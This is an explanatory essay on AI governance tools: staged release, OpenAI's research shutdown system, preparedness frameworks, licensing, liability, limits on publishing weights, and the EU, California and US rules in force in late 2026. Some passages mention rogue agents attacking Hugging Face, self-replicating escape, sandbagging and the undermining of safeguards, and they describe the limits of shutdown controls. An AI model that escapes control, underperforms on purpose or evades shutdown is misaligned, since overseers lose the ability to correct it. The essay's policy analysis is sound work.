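Staged release is a practical speed limit. Suppose a model gives one user in 100,000 lethal advice. If its developer releases it to 10 million people at once, about 100 may receive that advice. A trial with 1,000 users would probably miss the flaw, but a second stage with 100,000 would have a 63% chance of revealing it and would harm about one user on average. Staging delays the benefits, but the developer can speed up if the early stages go well.

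This protection works best when the harm grows with the number of users. A system that could escape and copy itself might need only one computer, so the important stages come before public release. In November 2026, OpenAI described three stages (research, use by its own staff and release to outsiders) and said that a model must pass a safety review before moving from one to the next.

The company also introduced a system for stopping models during research. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that each research job receives an identification number, and the software running the model checks this number before producing more output. The software starts rejecting a job's requests within 35 seconds of an order to stop it. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, output also stops if the system itself fails.

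At the pace of the July attack on Hugging Face, an agent could take only three or four actions in the 35 seconds OpenAI needs to shut down an experiment. But the 35 seconds start only after the shutdown order, which staff were slow to give in September. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that the automated monitors can now send the order themselves. The system still can't reverse what an agent has already done or stop a copy running on someone else's computer.

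These precautions have drawbacks. In August, OpenAI wrote that tighter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company can reverse most of these effects by relaxing its rules, but it can't recover the lost time.

Vitalik Buterin has suggested a switch that would let governments cut the world's available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two in an emergency. This could give people time to respond to a danger that no single company could stop. It would also interrupt useful work everywhere, and whoever controlled the switch would have the kind of concentrated power Buterin wants to avoid.

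### Rules for dangerous capabilities and large models

A government or company can leave most AI alone and apply strict rules only to models with particular abilities. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) prioritizes risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". The last criterion covers unrecoverable harm, but it also covers sudden damage that people could repair. The framework requires safeguards before release for a model with "High" capability, and during development for one with "Critical" capability.

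The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that a capability must meet all five criteria. If assessors had a 90% chance of recognising each one, and their errors were independent, they would recognise all five only 59% of the time.

The requirement that a risk be measurable is especially problematic because it may exclude the failures that most need reliable measurement. In 2025 OpenAI placed autonomous replication, deliberate underperformance and the undermining of safeguards in a research category because it was still developing ways to assess them. These are among the abilities that could let a system resist correction.

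Lawmakers often use a model's scale as a proxy for its danger, measuring scale by the number of calculations used in training. Developers can count these before anyone uses the model, and small projects remain exempt. But if training methods became twice as efficient each year, a model that takes 10^26 calculations today would take about 1.25 × 10^25 in three years. A fixed threshold of 10^26 would then miss an equally dangerous model while still covering large harmless ones. Lawmakers can change the threshold if they notice the problem in time.

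### Licensing

Under a licensing system, developers need permission before they train or release a model. Licensing could stop a dangerous project that reporting rules would only reveal. It could also stop many good projects, as the approval process for high-risk medical devices did, especially at inexperienced companies.

Suppose one model in 1,000 is dangerous, and a licensing board stops 80% of dangerous models but also refuses 5% of safe ones. For every 1,000 applications, the board prevents 0.8 disasters on average and blocks about 50 useful models. If each useful model is worth 10 units, society loses 500 units. The board is worthwhile if a disaster would do more than 625 units of harm, so it is much easier to justify as protection against ruin than against ordinary accidents.

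Helen Toner writes in AI Frontiers that many people worried about existential risk treated licensing as their standard recommendation for some months in 2023. That August she helped organise two workshops on how licensing might work, which concluded that it wasn't feasible, at least at the time.

A government can repeal a licensing law, but that won't bring back the companies that never started, and licence holders may lobby to keep newcomers out. Gans describes a more flexible proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, in which the government sets the required results and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose among their methods. Competition would preserve some diversity of approaches, though the government would have to stop regulators from attracting customers by being lenient.

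### Liability and insurance

Liability makes companies pay for the harm they cause but leaves them free to decide how to prevent it. Gans (2024) argues in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* that such after-the-fact rules often work better than restrictions in advance, although the best choice depends on the size of the possible harm. Liability can still discourage useful work. Gans's paper on adoption cites Galasso and Luo's finding that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability.

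Liability fails when the damage exceeds what the company can pay, as in the earlier example of a $500 billion company with a 1% risk of doing $5 trillion of damage. A government could charge the company $45 billion in advance, which is 1% of the $4.5 trillion it couldn't pay, and waive the charge if it installed the $10 billion safeguard. The company would then buy the safeguard because it costs less than the charge.

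Acemoglu and Lensman propose taxes of this kind, equal to the expected damage to society that companies don't already bear. They don't analyze taxes imposed after a disaster, partly because the threat of them may not be credible. A tax charged in advance could discourage companies even from risking extinction, after which nobody could sue. But somebody has to estimate the risk first, and a bad estimate could stop a valuable project or leave a dangerous one taxed too little.

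Compulsory insurance raises the amount available to victims, but it works best when accidents are independent. An insurer that covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $10 million, expects to pay $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, claims will exceed $200 million less than once in 500 years. If all the companies use the same model and fail together, the insurer faces a 1% chance each year of $10 billion in claims.

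American nuclear law spreads the cost of a reactor accident across the industry. Each reactor's owner buys about $500 million of insurance, and the owners together provide roughly $16 billion for a larger accident. If damages exceed that, Congress decides who pays. Such a fund can compensate people for a large recoverable loss, but no payment could repair extinction or permanent domination.

### Limits on publishing weights

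Delaying a model's publication to test it hinders researchers, small companies and defenders who want to examine or adapt it, and a long delay leaves more control with the largest developers.

The Chinese company Moonshot tried a narrower measure for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it published in November 2026. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the training text and practice tasks, while keeping general coding skills. The final model scored 81% on a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5% for a similar version trained without these measures.

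Moonshot's cut reversed only about a sixth of the model's improvement over its predecessor, which scored 33% according to The Next Web. If the remaining failures were random, an attacker who tried twice with the weaker version would succeed at least once 96% of the time, more often than one who tried once with the stronger version.

The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* notes that people can alter or remove a model's safety filters after downloading it. Removing hacking material before training makes misuse harder, because attackers have to restore the missing skills themselves. But anyone with enough data and computing power can do so by training the model further. The removal also hinders programmers who look for flaws in order to fix them, because they need some of the same skills.

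China has proposed a rule aimed at the same danger. According to The Indian Express, draft export controls from October 2026 would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that help people find software flaws. Restricting those tools could also slow down foreign defenders.

### Defensive technology first

Governments can also change the order in which technologies arrive. In 2022 Jonas Sandbrink and co-authors proposed delaying technologies that increase risk and speeding up those that reduce it, a strategy they called differential technology development. Buterin's d/acc similarly favours defensive technologies, including systems for cleaning indoor air, vaccines and secure software.

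Suppose a new AI tool can find flaws in widely used software, and defenders who have it repair a quarter of the remaining flaws each week. If they get the tool eight weeks before attackers do, they can remove 90% of the flaws by the time attacks begin. Everyone else waits only a short time, and the repairs remain useful even if the attacks never come.

Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, explains that the order of discoveries matters because whether one is ruinous depends partly on what defences exist when it arrives, just as a germ is less dangerous to an immune population. But he also quotes the mathematician John von Neumann's warning that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs". For instance, brain implants that help people keep up with AI could create new opportunities for misuse.

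Nielsen adds that there may be no defence against some discoveries. The only protection against a cheap way to make a large black hole on Earth, for example, would be to suppress the research leading to it. He considers this example implausible but takes self-replicating machines more seriously. Defensive technology can therefore reduce the cases that require prohibition but not eliminate them.

Gans also suggests funding neglected AI designs, so that regulators would have a safer one to switch to if the dominant design turned out to be harmful. He cites nuclear power, where early choices made for military reasons helped lock in designs that may not have been the safest or most efficient. Diversity of designs makes later correction easier, provided the alternatives don't share the same danger.

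### Toner's measures for preserving experimentation

Toner says she doesn't really have solutions, but her essay lists several measures that protect a society's freedom to experiment. She takes her criteria from the writer Virginia Postrel, who favours rules that let people act on their own knowledge, make enforceable commitments, criticise one another and compete.

Toner supports transparency and whistleblower protections, because outsiders can't correct dangers they don't know about. She wants independent auditors to check whether companies keep their commitments. She also values open models, which let many people test and improve AI, but would add some "precautionary friction" before developers publish the most advanced ones. She supports defensive technology too, though she finds it harder to connect with Postrel's criteria.

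These measures block few good outcomes, and governments could easily reverse them. But they mainly reveal dangers, so someone still needs the power to act on what auditors and whistleblowers report.

### The law in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers have to test the model, reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

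The Act defines systemic risk broadly, to include large effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A code of practice that companies can use to show compliance concentrates on four areas, which OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists as cyberattacks, mass-casualty weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Companies following the code are also expected to consider whether a harm would be hard or impossible to reverse when they look for other systemic risks.

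California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report critical incidents, but not to get a licence. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which a model helps with a mass-casualty weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

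A federal executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But the same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Lawfare later described the result as a licensing system in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell how it treats irreversible harm.

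| Rule | What it covers | Does it separate unrecoverable harm? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | models with systemic risk | no, but the code of practice considers reversibility |
| California's SB 53 | large models and catastrophic incidents | no |
| US access framework | leading models before release | unknown |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | capabilities that meet five criteria | partly |

SB 53 would put an attack that killed 51 people in the same category as one that killed everybody. It would exclude a product that killed 40 people in each of 100 separate incidents. Both SB 53 and the European code mention loss of control, which is one way a failure could become unrecoverable, but they don't distinguish a brief escape from an irreversible one. OpenAI's compliance document blurs the distinction further by using "systemic" for the risks that both laws cover.

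### Objections that the rules are too weak or too broad

Critics who want stronger rules point out that companies still write most of the important promises themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt development if dangerous abilities appear before adequate safeguards do. After the breach of Hugging Face, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026) reported that experts were concerned OpenAI might already have passed the point where it had promised to stop. OpenAI's policy was voluntary, although European law now requires leading developers to have a safety policy.

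Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who assessed the safety policies of 12 companies, note that new laws increasingly use these policies to hold companies to account. If a company commits to little in its policy, a law enforcing that policy will add little protection. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without similar safeguards, provided overall risk doesn't increase. That may keep one company from bearing all the disadvantages of caution, but it also weakens OpenAI's commitment when competition is strongest.

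Some critics want limits on the pace of development itself. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites two recent proposals, one from the AI Futures Project and one from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Such limits could give safety research time to catch up. They would also delay benefits from models that prove safe, and a limit in one country might move the work elsewhere.

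Critics who find the rules too broad have a good argument against SB 53's threshold. Society has recovered from many accidents that killed more than 50 people, so the number alone doesn't justify treating a technology as a threat to civilisation. The European definition is even broader. Gans warns that regulation, or even the prospect of it, could delay benefits that are already visible in order to prevent harms that may never appear.

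Part of this dispute comes from using one threshold for two purposes. Reporting duties and liability suit large but recoverable harms, and 50 casualties may be a reasonable trigger for them. Compulsory halts, licences or limits on weights need a stronger reason, such as a credible account of how a failure could spread beyond repair. But requiring proof would repeat the weakness of OpenAI's "measurable" criterion, because some dangers may become measurable only when it is too late.

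Lawmakers could give the stricter rules an expiry date, so a mistaken restriction ends unless they renew it. An expiry date would not protect against a mistaken permission to publish weights in the same way, because people would keep their copies after the law changed.
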